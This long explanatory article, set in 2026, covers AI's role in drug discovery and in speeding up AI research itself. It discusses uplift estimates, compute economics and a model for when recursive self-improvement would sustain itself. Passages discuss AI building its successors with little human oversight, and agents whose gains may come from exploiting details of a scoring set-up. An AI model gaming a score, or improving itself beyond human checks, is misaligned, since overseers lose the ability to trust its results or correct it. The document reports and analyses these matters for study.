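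AI can help such a scientist choose the right ten, and one of Anthropic's partners, Emma Lundberg's laboratory at Stanford, is testing how well. The lab will have Claude and human experts each predict which genes affect cilia, tiny antenna-like structures on cells, and then test every gene to see who found more. A single small screen can cost over $20,000, so a result in Claude's favour would matter more than another fast analysis.

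Autonomous laboratories could ease the shortage of people to do lab work, but they are still mostly a plan. On Anthropic's *Claude for Life Science Teams*, a customer says its work with Claude is laying "the foundation for the autonomous labs of the future". In the protein experiment, Claude ran the software while outside laboratories made and tested the molecules.

Biology is also harder to teach to AI. Eric Kauderer-Abrams, who runs Anthropic's life sciences team, told SynBioBeta that the field often has no "single unambiguous source of truth" to train a model on. A model can practise on thousands of mathematical problems in the time it takes to grow one dish of cells. Safety rules are another limit, and in August Anthropic was still blocking life science research in its most capable model because the same skills could help someone make a biological weapon.

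### AI-designed drugs in human trials

By November 2026 the FDA had approved no drug that AI had discovered or designed, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The closest to approval was zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis. Campbell (2026) reports in *EADV 2026* that 36.5% of patients taking it in a Phase III trial had completely clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 13.9% of those on a rival pill. The FDA is expected to decide in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

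Whether this would be the first approval of an AI drug depends on how "AI drug" is defined. Nimbus Therapeutics, which discovered zasocitinib, used machine learning and physics-based simulations to assess more than 13,000 compounds against a known target. Its head of research said that "first AI-approved drug" was "not the term I would use" for a compound the company identified in 2020.

Rentosertib has a better claim to the title. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs, and AI systems at the biotechnology company Insilico Medicine proposed both the target and the molecule. *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*, a review of the field, reports that the preclinical work took about 18 months, compared with a typical four to five years. In a 12-week trial of 71 patients, lung capacity rose by 98.4 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 on placebo. Insilico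 Medicine (2026) announced the first Phase III patient in September.

That trial will treat about 320 people for a year each, and AIAIAI.FYI lists October 2029 as the expected date for its main results. Finding patients and monitoring their lungs is the slowest remaining part. AI saved roughly three years at the start, but the drug, whose discovery began around 2019 or 2020, would still take about a decade to reach patients.

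Other AI drugs have failed. Verge Genomics dropped a treatment for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a fatal nerve disease, after an early trial (Bilodeau, 2026, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*). *Big Pharma Bets Big on AI* lists drugs from BenevolentAI and Recursion among those that reached Phase II and went no further.

A Boston Consulting Group analysis of about two dozen AI-discovered molecules, described in ProMarket, found that 80 to 90% succeeded in Phase I but only about 40% succeeded in Phase II, which is the usual rate for the industry. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* offers a plausible explanation. Phase I mainly tests whether a molecule is safe and behaves well in the body, and AI can help design molecules with these properties. Phase II tests whether acting on the target helps patients, which depends on whether scientists have understood the disease.

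AI's advantage in Phase I may be smaller than it looks. If the usual success rate is 50%, an 85% rate would get 1.7 times as many drugs through the phase. AIAIAI.FYI cites an FDA figure of about 70% for the usual rate, which would make it 1.2 times as many. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* adds that most AI projects have worked on well-understood biology, where safety problems are less likely anyway.

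Too few AI-enabled drugs have completed Phase II to rule out a real improvement in success rates at that stage. IntuitionLabs, a software company, cites a 2026 count of 117 AI-enabled drugs that had entered human trials, of which 60 had completed Phase I and eight Phase II. By common statistical standards, it would take about 47 completed Phase II programmes to distinguish a true success rate of 60% from one of 40%.

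Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, says in The Decoder's *Anthropic launches its own drug discovery programs* that a finished drug candidate takes about 12 years to reach approval. He estimates that about 40% of that time goes on handling information and running operations, and that AI could reduce this part sharply. The rest is biological work in cell tests, animal studies and human trials, which he does not expect to shrink much. Removing the 40% entirely would leave 7.2 years, making the process about 1.7 times as fast. He also thinks success rates could double from 8% to 16%, which would double the number of new drugs from the same number of candidates.

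Anthropic has the much more ambitious goal of making the entire process of life sciences research and development ten times as fast, according to SynBioBeta's report on Kauderer-Abrams's team. By Narasimhan's figures, that would cut 12 years to 1.2. Even if all the other work took no time, the biological part would have to become six times as fast, and no AI company has yet reported such a change.

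Anthropic has also started its own search for drugs against neglected diseases, but the search covers only the stages before human trials. R&D World noted that Kauderer-Abrams did not say what would happen to any promising candidates. The publication saw the programme as partly a way to win credibility with drug companies that might buy Claude Science.

### Whether the fields sped up in the expected order

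Progress broadly followed the expected order. By the end of 2026, AI had transformed the search for software flaws and was solving great problems in mathematics. In biology it had sped up analysis and early design, while medicine had faster starts but no approved drug and no measured reduction in the length of trials. Algorithms are the exception, at least in public records, and they show that a field may not speed up even if it doesn't need physical experiments.

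Critics such as Cowen and Narayanan would also have predicted this pattern, so it is only weak evidence for Amodei's view over theirs. They disagree with him about how much AI will eventually loosen the limits, and evidence from a field that has barely begun to use AI cannot settle that.

The drugs now in late trials come from AI systems built around 2020, so their ordinary Phase II results are weak evidence about what the models of 2026 can do. Even on Narasimhan's faster timetable, a drug candidate finished in 2026 would not reach approval until 2033 or 2034. If AI has become better at choosing targets, Phase II success rates should rise years before approvals do.

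## AI that improves AI: how Anthropic's leaders changed their emphasis

The AI that helps to choose drug targets in 2030 may be far better than the AI of 2026, depending partly on how much AI can speed up its own development. Amodei left that question to a footnote in *Machines of Loving Grace*. By January 2026 he was giving this speed-up as a reason to expect powerful AI soon, and by December Kaplan was writing that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight".

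### From a footnote to a forecast

In footnote 10 of the 2024 essay, Amodei assumed that powerful AI would probably help create even more powerful AI. He expected the effect to be "smaller than you might imagine" because of the decreasing marginal returns to intelligence. AI would keep getting smarter quickly, but factors other than intelligence would eventually limit what it could do. Analysing those factors, he wrote, "is what matters most to the speed of scientific progress outside AI".

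Fifteen months later, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that AI was already "substantially accelerating the rate of our progress" in building new models at Anthropic. He thought this feedback loop "may be only 1–2 years away" from the stage at which "the current generation of AI autonomously builds the next". On that estimate, recursive self-improvement could begin in 2027 or early 2028. Other forecasts are later. A simple model by Thomas Kwa, in METR's *Notes* for February 2026, predicts that AI will do 99% of AI research and development in about 2032.

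Footnote 10 is mainly about science outside AI, while the January passage is about AI's own progress. Despite the apparent reversal, Amodei can consistently believe that AI will soon build its successors and that cell cultures and clinical trials will still hold back medicine.

But his emphasis did change. In 2024 he treated the loop as a side issue and expected it to matter less than people imagined. In January 2026 he said it had already started, which is a claim about Anthropic's daily work.

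The two essays are in some tension. If returns to intelligence diminish, they should diminish in AI research too, but the January passage includes no limiting factor that would slow the loop. The 2024 forecast for biology also makes little allowance for AI that keeps improving after it becomes powerful, as Mowshowitz objected. If the loop is strong, AI in the fifth year could be much better than in the first at finding ways around slow experiments. That would be a reason to shorten the 5 to 10 years as well as to expect them to start sooner.

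### How AI helps to build its successor

Companies develop a new model in roughly five steps, though in practice the steps overlap.

1. **Ideas.** Researchers propose changes, such as a new way to filter the training text, a different network design or better practice tasks for reinforcement learning.
2. **Code.** Engineers write the software to try each change and get it to run on large numbers of chips.
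3. **Experiments.** Researchers train small models with and without the change and compare them. Many ideas fail at this point.
4. **Training.** The changes that worked go into a full-size training run.
5. **Evaluation.** Staff test the new model's abilities and safety, and then use it to help with the next round.

AI can help with all five. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic quotes an employee who said that people still had the ideas, while models could implement, test and evaluate them about ten times as fast as before.

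A successful round usually improves algorithmic efficiency, meaning that a model of a given ability takes less compute to train. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a September 2026 paper by Tom Cunningham, Parker Whitfill and seven others, gives an example. Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, by a factor of 700, or about 2.5-fold a year.

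Very little in this loop has to wait for cells or patients, and companies rarely need a regulator's permission to run an experiment on their own computers. Law and politics matter more when companies want to build new data centres. In the United States, local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

Compute is the most obvious limiting factor. A company needs it to run experiments, to run the AI agents that do research and to train the final model. The paper cites an Epoch AI estimate that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. Most of the rest went to experiments and unreleased models.

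Experiments take time as well as chips. If researchers can tell whether a change helps only after a month of training, they need either more chips working in parallel or an earlier sign of success, much as drug developers need surrogate endpoints. Training data can also run short, particularly for tasks that are hard to score.

Human attention is another limit. As Claude wrote more code, Anthropic found that people could not review it fast enough, which is a typical effect of Amdahl's law. Employees also came up with far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company could pursue.

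In *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark consider the objection that the work humans still do, choosing which problems to pursue, matters most. They reply that big new ideas arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which AI is already good at. They therefore expect "compounding acceleration" even if AI never develops good research taste, because people could set directions while Claude did everything else.

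That argument supports a large but limited speedup, because by Amdahl's law the work left to people would still cap it. To exceed that cap, AI would have to take over more of the work or help people do it faster. Favaro and Clark think AI may take over more of it, since research taste could be another ability that AI lacks for a while and then acquires.

### When the loop would sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues define self-sustaining acceleration as AI progress that keeps getting faster even when the number of human researchers and the amount of compute stay the same. This differs from recursive self-improvement. The paper's models show that a machine able to design better machines might not lead to an intelligence explosion, because improvements may become harder to find or some other input may run short. The mathematician I. J. Good had written in 1965 that such a machine would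 "unquestionably" lead to one.

Whether progress accelerates depends on a number that we can call *r*. It is the percentage by which the flow of new improvements rises when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%:

*r* = direct effect + (effect of efficiency on AI capability × effect of AI capability on research)

The direct effect comes from earlier discoveries, which can give researchers something to build on but can also use up the easy ideas. This effect has been well below 1 in industries from agriculture to computer chips. The part in brackets represents the feedback loop.

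Progress accelerates only if *r* is greater than 1. Raising efficiency from 2 to 4 takes twice as much total improvement as raising it from 1 to 2, so the second doubling is quicker only if improvements arrive more than twice as fast. Each doubling takes 2^(1 − *r*) times as long as the one before. The table shows how long successive doublings would take, in months, if the first took a year.

| *r* | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
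|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 | 17 | 24 | 34 | 48 |
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 1.1 | 12 | 11.2 | 10.4 | 9.7 | 9.1 |
| 1.5 | 12 | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 | 3 |

With an *r* of 1.5, infinitely many doublings would fit into 41 months. That is impossible, so *r* would have to fall at some point. But the change at the threshold is gradual. With an *r* of 1.1, progress speeds up so slowly that outsiders might take years to notice, and with an *r* of 0.5, efficiency still rises 32-fold in about 11 years.

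*r* will probably change over time. If software already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity, rewriting it can at most double its speed. AI may also speed up only some parts of training, so that the other parts come to take up most of the time. Either limit could produce what the paper calls a growth spurt, a burst of acceleration that then fades.

### Whether AI had reached the threshold

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also makes a rough estimate of the loop's strength. It measures AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In these terms the condition becomes

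return to research × research gain per index point × 6.5 > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. The paper sets it to 1 because efficiency and inputs both seemed to be tripling every year. Models have gained 6.5 points each time training compute rose by a factor of about 2.7, and the paper assumes that better algorithms have the same effect. The threshold is therefore about 15% more research output per point.

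To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 and which scores 16 points lower. Over roughly the same period, estimates of AI's uplift for engineers went from nothing conclusive to the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in a survey. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, a little more than half of what a self-sustaining acceleration would need. The researchers think even this figure is very likely too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and because their own labour is only one of the inputs to research.

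The conclusion that AI had not reached the threshold depends on which estimates are used, though. It assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, an estimate from 2024 that covers only pretraining. The paper also lists a 2026 estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year across all of training. With that figure and the same growth in inputs, the return to research would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7% per point, below the estimated gain of 9%. But if the true uplift was only twofold, the gain would be about 4% per point, below both thresholds.

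The inputs may have grown faster too. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had risen 100-fold in six months. Faster growth in inputs would mean a lower return to research. The average over 16 points also would not show any recent change, and according to the paper, the gain per point has probably been increasing.

An outside assessment has since found faster progress at Anthropic. AP (2026) reported in November that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year before. However, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a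 year. But faster progress alone does not show that the acceleration will compound, because Anthropic was also adding compute.

An acceleration could also be narrow. AI might become extremely good at improving algorithms, where a computer can check the result, without making equal progress at work that needs judgment. Current models are already uneven in this way. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. AI might then solve old problems in mathematics while changing little in less orderly fields.

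### Whether research labour can replace compute

AI can supply a great deal of research labour, but the loop may still stall if that labour needs more chips to be useful. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes software progress as a matter of trying ideas and seeing which ones work. Without compute, researchers can't find out which of their ideas are good, and without researchers, the compute has nothing worth running. He uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

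software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

By this formula, 100 times as much labour with the same compute makes progress 12.6 times as fast, and adding more labour can increase the speed without limit. But the formula assumes that labour can replace compute fairly easily. With the same weights and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, which makes it harder to replace compute with labour, no amount of labour could make progress more than 2.2 times as fast.

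Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth. In 2025 Whitfill and Cheryl Wu studied how AI companies responded to changes in the relative prices of researchers and compute to try to find out, but their results were inconclusive. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that a company could test the question directly by giving its teams random amounts of labour and compute. A cheaper experiment would vary the amount of AI labour instead. The cheapest option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

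Such evidence would also help explain the speedup at Anthropic, 80% of which METR attributed to AI. Tadepalli argues that a company has a strong incentive to buy more compute when its researchers become more productive. When he includes this extra compute, AI's share falls below 50%. He concludes that limits on research compute would be a good way to slow AI development. That is true only if companies can't easily make up for missing chips with more AI labour.

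Compute also affects how much a discovery improves efficiency. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which a new network design improves efficiency by 10% in a small training run but fourfold in one 100,000 times larger. Someone looking back might credit the whole fourfold gain to research, although much of it depended on larger computers. If the supply of chips stopped growing, such algorithms would bring smaller gains than the historical record suggests.

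Davidson accepts that this weakens the case for an intelligence explosion based on software alone, though probably not by much. He guesses that AI companies measure their algorithmic progress every few months. Training runs don't grow much in that time, so the companies' estimates should contain little of this error. He asks the companies to publish the data needed to check this.

### What Kaplan disclosed about compute

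On 4 December 2026, Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had accounted for most of the recent growth in AI capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Public estimates had usually been higher.

backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that the total includes reinforcement learning and that many models used considerably less. But "most" allows exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov replied to backslashN that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more.

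Kaplan's comparison of older models shows how much a model's capability can change after pretraining. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text, but Radar Digital reports that they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. Kaplan attributes such gains to reinforcement learning. He also compared OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and o3. GPT-4.5 was better at predicting text but scored 137 on the same index, against 149 for o3. The comparison between companies is rough, because they measure prediction on different texts.

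In IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on the disclosure, another Anthropic co-founder, Sam McCandlish, says that progress may speed up as AI takes over more research on algorithms, even if training runs grow little. He also says Anthropic believes it trains models more efficiently than its competitors, though it cannot see their figures. These claims are flattering to Anthropic, and outsiders have little data to test them.

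Kaplan nevertheless called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. His two statements are consistent because the final training run uses only a small part of a company's compute. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour. A run of 10²⁶ operations would then take about 70 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, enough for about 70 such runs. Much of that money goes on serving customers, but it also pays for the experiments that lead to better algorithms.

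Kaplan's figures are therefore good evidence that a leading model doesn't need an enormous training run. They are weaker evidence for self-sustaining acceleration. That requires algorithms to improve ever faster with a fixed supply of chips, but Anthropic's researchers made their discoveries while the company's compute spending was growing about fourfold a year.

Compute need not stay fixed, because better models bring in revenue and investment that pay for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues include this economic loop in a fuller version of their model, where it can help sustain an acceleration that software alone could not. They expect the loop to work more slowly, since someone has to make the chips and build the data centres.

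Outsiders could judge this better if they knew how companies divide their compute. The paper found no public data on how much AI developers spend on running AI researchers. The same month, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that companies report how they allocate compute, how much AI research is done by AI, and how well people oversee AI agents. Anthropic published a first set of its own figures.

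### Three possible futures

In *When AI builds itself*, Favaro and Clark describe three ways the loop might develop. They make clear which ones they expect but give no numerical probabilities.

They consider a stall unlikely. The trends might level off if more compute and data don't produce good research judgment, or if chip factories and power grids can't expand fast enough. A sudden loss of chips or electricity could have the same effect. They include this scenario "for completeness" and say that no ability they can measure has yet stopped following the trend. Even if progress stalls, they expect large changes as today's AI spreads, with companies of 100 people increasingly able to do the work of 1,000.

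They think a future of compounding gains is likely. AI would do most of the work of developing AI, while people still chose the directions and judged the results. A company of 100 people might then do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Progress would depend on how quickly organisations found and removed their next bottleneck, as Anthropic has had to do with code review.

The third possibility is full recursive self-improvement, which Favaro and Clark call plausible but not inevitable. AI systems would design their own successors, and the pace would depend on the supply of compute and how quickly they found more efficient algorithms. People would mostly oversee and check the work. Favaro and Clark are least certain about safety in this future. Small faults in a model's behaviour might grow as each generation built the next, or capable and well-behaved models might find solutions that people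 had missed.

A month earlier, Clark had put the chance of this at 60% or more by the end of 2028. Other forecasters had been more cautious about a related question, whether effective compute (which combines chips and better algorithms) would be growing three times as fast by 2029. In an August 2025 METR study that *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites, AI experts gave a median chance of 20%, and people with strong forecasting records gave 8%. Those estimates predate most of the progress of 2026, and the growth rate could triple without AI ever building its successor alone.

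Favaro and Clark expect AI that can automate its own development to be good at other sciences, and think that robots might improve quickly soon afterwards. Some of the benefits described in *Machines of Loving Grace* could then arrive fast. But more intelligence would not shorten the decades needed to observe a drug's long-term effects, the wait for an election or the years it takes to become old friends. Most people would still experience change at the speed of these slower processes, however quickly AI improved.

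## What Anthropic reports about AI in its own research

How soon AI could build its successor depends partly on how much of that work it already does. In its June 2026 report on AI building itself, Anthropic published figures on how much of the company's engineering and research Claude does. Anthropic collected almost all of these figures itself, and in some cases Claude judged work that Claude had done.

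### The share of code that Claude writes

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released an early version of its coding agent, Claude Code.

Amodei had predicted a faster change. At the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025, he said that in three to six months AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code", and that in twelve months it might be writing essentially all of it. He added that programmers would still have to specify what they wanted. The 90% prediction was wrong for software in general. In February 2026, five months after the six-month limit had passed, METR (2026) put Claude Code's share of the changes saved on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, at about 4%. That figure omits other AI tools and code copied from a chatbot, which leaves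 no trace, but a total near 90% is very unlikely.

The prediction came closer to being true inside Anthropic, whose leaders have publicly estimated that Claude writes 90% or more of the company's code. Their estimate includes scripts and experimental code, while the 80% figure covers only merged code. Anthropic considers the 80% figure conservative because its records omit some of Claude's work and because some of the remaining lines were generated automatically by other programs.

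Anthropic says its engineers merge eight times as much code as in 2024. If Claude wrote exactly 80% of it, the other 20% would be 1.6 times everything those engineers merged in 2024. They are unlikely to be writing more code by hand than they did before they had agents, so much of that 20% probably comes from machines too.

AI can write most of the code at a company without making its engineers much more productive. An author at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very little value. A reader objected that engineers are responsible for what they merge, so for the guess to be right, the quality of merged code would have had to fall a lot. Both could be right, since a reviewer can approve a well-written tool that hardly anyone needs.

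### Eight times as much code

The amount of code merged per engineer per day was flat from 2021 to 2024. It then rose to 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025, 5.8 times in early 2026 and eight times in the second quarter, according to METR researcher Kwa (2026). Anthropic says the eightfold figure describes the "typical" engineer, but Kwa notes that it is the total divided by the number of contributors. A few extremely productive people could therefore raise it even if the median engineer's output changed little.

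Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures the number of lines of code, not their quality. AI may also use more lines to do the same job. In a METR trial from early 2025, ten developers worked on some tasks with AI and others without. They added an estimated 1.22 to 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing the eightfold increase by the central estimate of 1.83 reduces it to 4.4. Kwa doubts that longer code accounts for more than about a factor of two, because output more than tripled after AI was already writing most of the code.

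Some of the extra code also goes into jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. Anthropic had tolerated those errors because other work mattered more, so fixing them was worth much less than four years of research.

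The evidence on quality is mixed. Many of Anthropic's staff think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026, though not everyone agrees. The company also has a Claude model read the records of coding sessions. A session counts as successful if the agent clearly did what the user asked without needing correction. On the most open-ended problems, the success rate rose from 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026. In one such case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tested the settings one at a time and traced the crashes to an obscure debugging option in about two hours, which would normally take two or three days.

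The rise in the success rate is more trustworthy than its level. The level may be misleading because users can't correct mistakes that nobody has noticed, and Hong found that AI models tended to prefer their own output to better human work. Human judges can also be much stricter than automatic ones. In March 2026 METR found that software project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written fixes that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a standard collection of real bugs. The rise is more reliable because even a biased judge can detect a trend if its bias stays constant and people keep bringing Claude similar problems. However, Anthropic warns that changes in workload can cause short-term swings.

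Claude also reviews every proposed change to Anthropic's code. Anthropic tested this reviewer on old changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Anthropic did not say how many harmless changes it would also have flagged, which matters because a reviewer that flagged every change would have caught every bug.

### How much more the researchers get done

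In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa argued that the increase in AI-written code shows the technology is helpful rather than "a great leap". The Georgia Tech computer scientist Mark Riedl complained that the big AI companies were "jumping on the 'recursive self-improvement' hype train". Anthropic did not respond when the magazine asked about criticism that it had overstated its systems' abilities.

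Giansiracusa is right that the code figures alone cannot establish a great leap. A better measure is uplift, or how many times more a person produces with AI than without it. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people across its research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower, but finds it plausible that many of its technical staff do their core work several times faster.

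Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, the number would mean Anthropic would be equally happy to give up AI in exchange for all its technical employees doing four hours of work in every hour. The author would expect powerful AI much sooner if that were true. A month before the poll, Amodei told Patel that coding models gave a total speedup of perhaps 15 to 20%. He was estimating the effect on the whole process, which is naturally smaller than the effect on one person's output, but the gap between the two figures is large.

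People often misjudge how AI affects their productivity. In METR's early 2025 trial, experienced open-source developers chose tasks from their own projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. They thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but tasks took 19% longer when they could use it.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers. AI cut the time per task by 18% for the ten who had taken part before and by 4% for the 47 newcomers, though either result could be due to chance. METR thinks the trial probably underestimates the benefit. Some developers refused to join because they did not want to work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One held back tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that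 would take 20 by hand.

Two ways of correcting Anthropic's poll for the error in the first trial give very different results. Developers in that trial overestimated their time savings by about 40 percentage points. Producing four times as much means spending 75% less time on the same work, so subtracting 40 points leaves a saving of 35%, or an uplift of about 1.5. Alternatively, the trial's tasks took about 1.5 times as long as the developers believed, and dividing the fourfold uplift by that ratio gives 2.7. Neither correction is reliable, because Anthropic's staff had much better models and more practice than the trial's developers.

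Another difficulty is that doing tasks faster can create less value than people expect. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April and asked about speed and value separately. The median respondent reported working three times as fast. METR asked about added value in three ways, and the median estimates were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. For example, a researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week but gain little from having it. Anthropic partly avoids this problem by asking about projects that people would have done anyway.

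Even the value estimates may be too high. Seven respondents claimed gains of tenfold or more on at least two of the value questions. METR could check public work by two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, possibly because they knew about the earlier trial. METR advises AI companies to ask about value and to survey managers, who may be less biased than the people doing the work.

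METR (2026) had a language model read 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its technical staff and estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from 1.5-fold to 13-fold. METR uses this method to find an upper limit on the savings, and the method does not cover work the staff did not give to Claude.

### From lines of code to uplift

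Kwa worked out what eight times as much code would imply for researchers' output. He assumed that they used to spend half their time coding, that the new code was as good as the old, and that AI helped with nothing else. In the simplest economic model, the uplift *U* is then

*U* = *M*^β

where *M* is the increase in code and β is the share of time that went on coding before AI. With *M* = 8 and β = 0.5, the uplift is 2.83.

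This model sets the elasticity of substitution between code and other work to 1. The true value is unknown, but Kwa found that it hardly matters when code output has risen eightfold.

| Elasticity of substitution | Speedup in coding needed | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

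When extra code is of little use without more of the other work, researchers shift their time away from coding. They would then merge eight times as much code only if AI made coding enormously faster, which would free a lot of time for other work. When code can easily replace other work, researchers spend nearly all their time coding, and a much smaller speedup would produce the same increase.

Kwa also considered that AI may speed up unimportant code more than important code, which would lower the uplift to between 2.33 and 2.66. His central estimate is about 2.5.

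The estimate is more sensitive to the other assumptions. If researchers had spent only a third of their time coding, the simple formula would give an uplift of exactly 2. If AI-written code is 1.83 times as wordy, Kwa's version that distinguishes important from unimportant code gives 1.84 to 2.08. His METR colleague Nate Rush agrees that a twofold uplift is plausible but thinks Kwa relies too much on a single measure. Rush suggests that, excluding wordiness and low-value code, the real increase in code may be closer to 2.5-fold, which would make the uplift about 1.6. If AI also made researchers 1.3 times as fast at everything except coding, Kwa's original estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22.

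Kwa's result is compatible with Anthropic's April 2026 statement that AI's contribution was "well short of" doubling the company's overall pace of progress, because progress also depends on compute. By the formula Tadepalli used, an uplift of 2.83 makes progress only 1.77 times as fast.

The poll is harder to reconcile with that statement, because a fourfold uplift would make progress 2.1 times as fast by the same formula. Either the staff overestimated their output or the formula gives labour too much weight. Overestimation is more likely, given Anthropic's own doubts about the poll and the track record of such self-reports. Most of the evidence from the spring of 2026 fits an uplift of about two, perhaps somewhat more, which is smaller than the headline figures but still a large change in how an AI company works.

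### Experiments with a goal that people set

Anthropic gives each model it releases code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a set of correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. By April 2026, Mythos Preview was making it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast.

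The comparison between models is fair because they all start from the same code. But the size of the speedup depends on how inefficient that code is, and Anthropic warns against treating it as a speedup in real training. AI gained far less in the image-classifier contest, where people had already removed most of the inefficiency. Anthropic also does not say how much faster a person could make its code with a week instead of a day.

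A safety project published in April 2026 gave Claude more freedom. The problem was whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The lower benchmark was the weak supervisor's own performance, and the upper one was the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. The score is the share of the gap between them that a method recovers:

(result − lower benchmark)/(upper benchmark − lower benchmark)

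If the benchmarks were 60% and 80%, a result of 70% would recover half the gap. Two researchers recovered about 23% of the actual gap in roughly a week. A group of Claude agents, which proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared their findings, recovered 97%.

The agents used about $18,000 of compute and worked for a combined 800 hours, roughly ten times what two people working ordinary hours would put in over a week. Humans chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, which gave the agents a clear number to improve. The agents' result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. This is a common danger when researchers optimise against a score, because a method can work by exploiting details of the test set-up. The project is good evidence that agents can run a long series of experiments without help, but weaker evidence that they found a better way to supervise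 AI.

### Whether AI has research taste

People still chose the goals in both of these cases. Anthropic acknowledges large gaps in Claude's ability to do this, and says people have the advantage in research taste, or judgment about which problems, experiments and results are worth pursuing. The company tested a small part of that skill. It picked 129 moments from coding sessions between January and March 2026 at which a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. It showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether Claude or the researcher had the better idea.

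Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64%. Anthropic says this is not a like-for-like comparison because it chose moments when the person had made a mistake. At 127 other moments, when the person had made a good choice, the models won about 20% of the time.

The two results can be combined. If researchers go wrong at a share *p* of decisions, the model's overall success rate is roughly

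0.64*p* + 0.20(1 − *p*)

This reaches 50% only if *p* is about 0.68. So Claude's judgment would be better overall only if researchers made the wrong choice in more than two-thirds of their decisions, which is hard to believe of skilled staff. Claude could still give a useful second opinion when someone is stuck. Another weakness of the test is that nobody carried out Claude's suggestions, so the judge knew how the researcher's choice had turned out but had to imagine what would have followed from Claude's.

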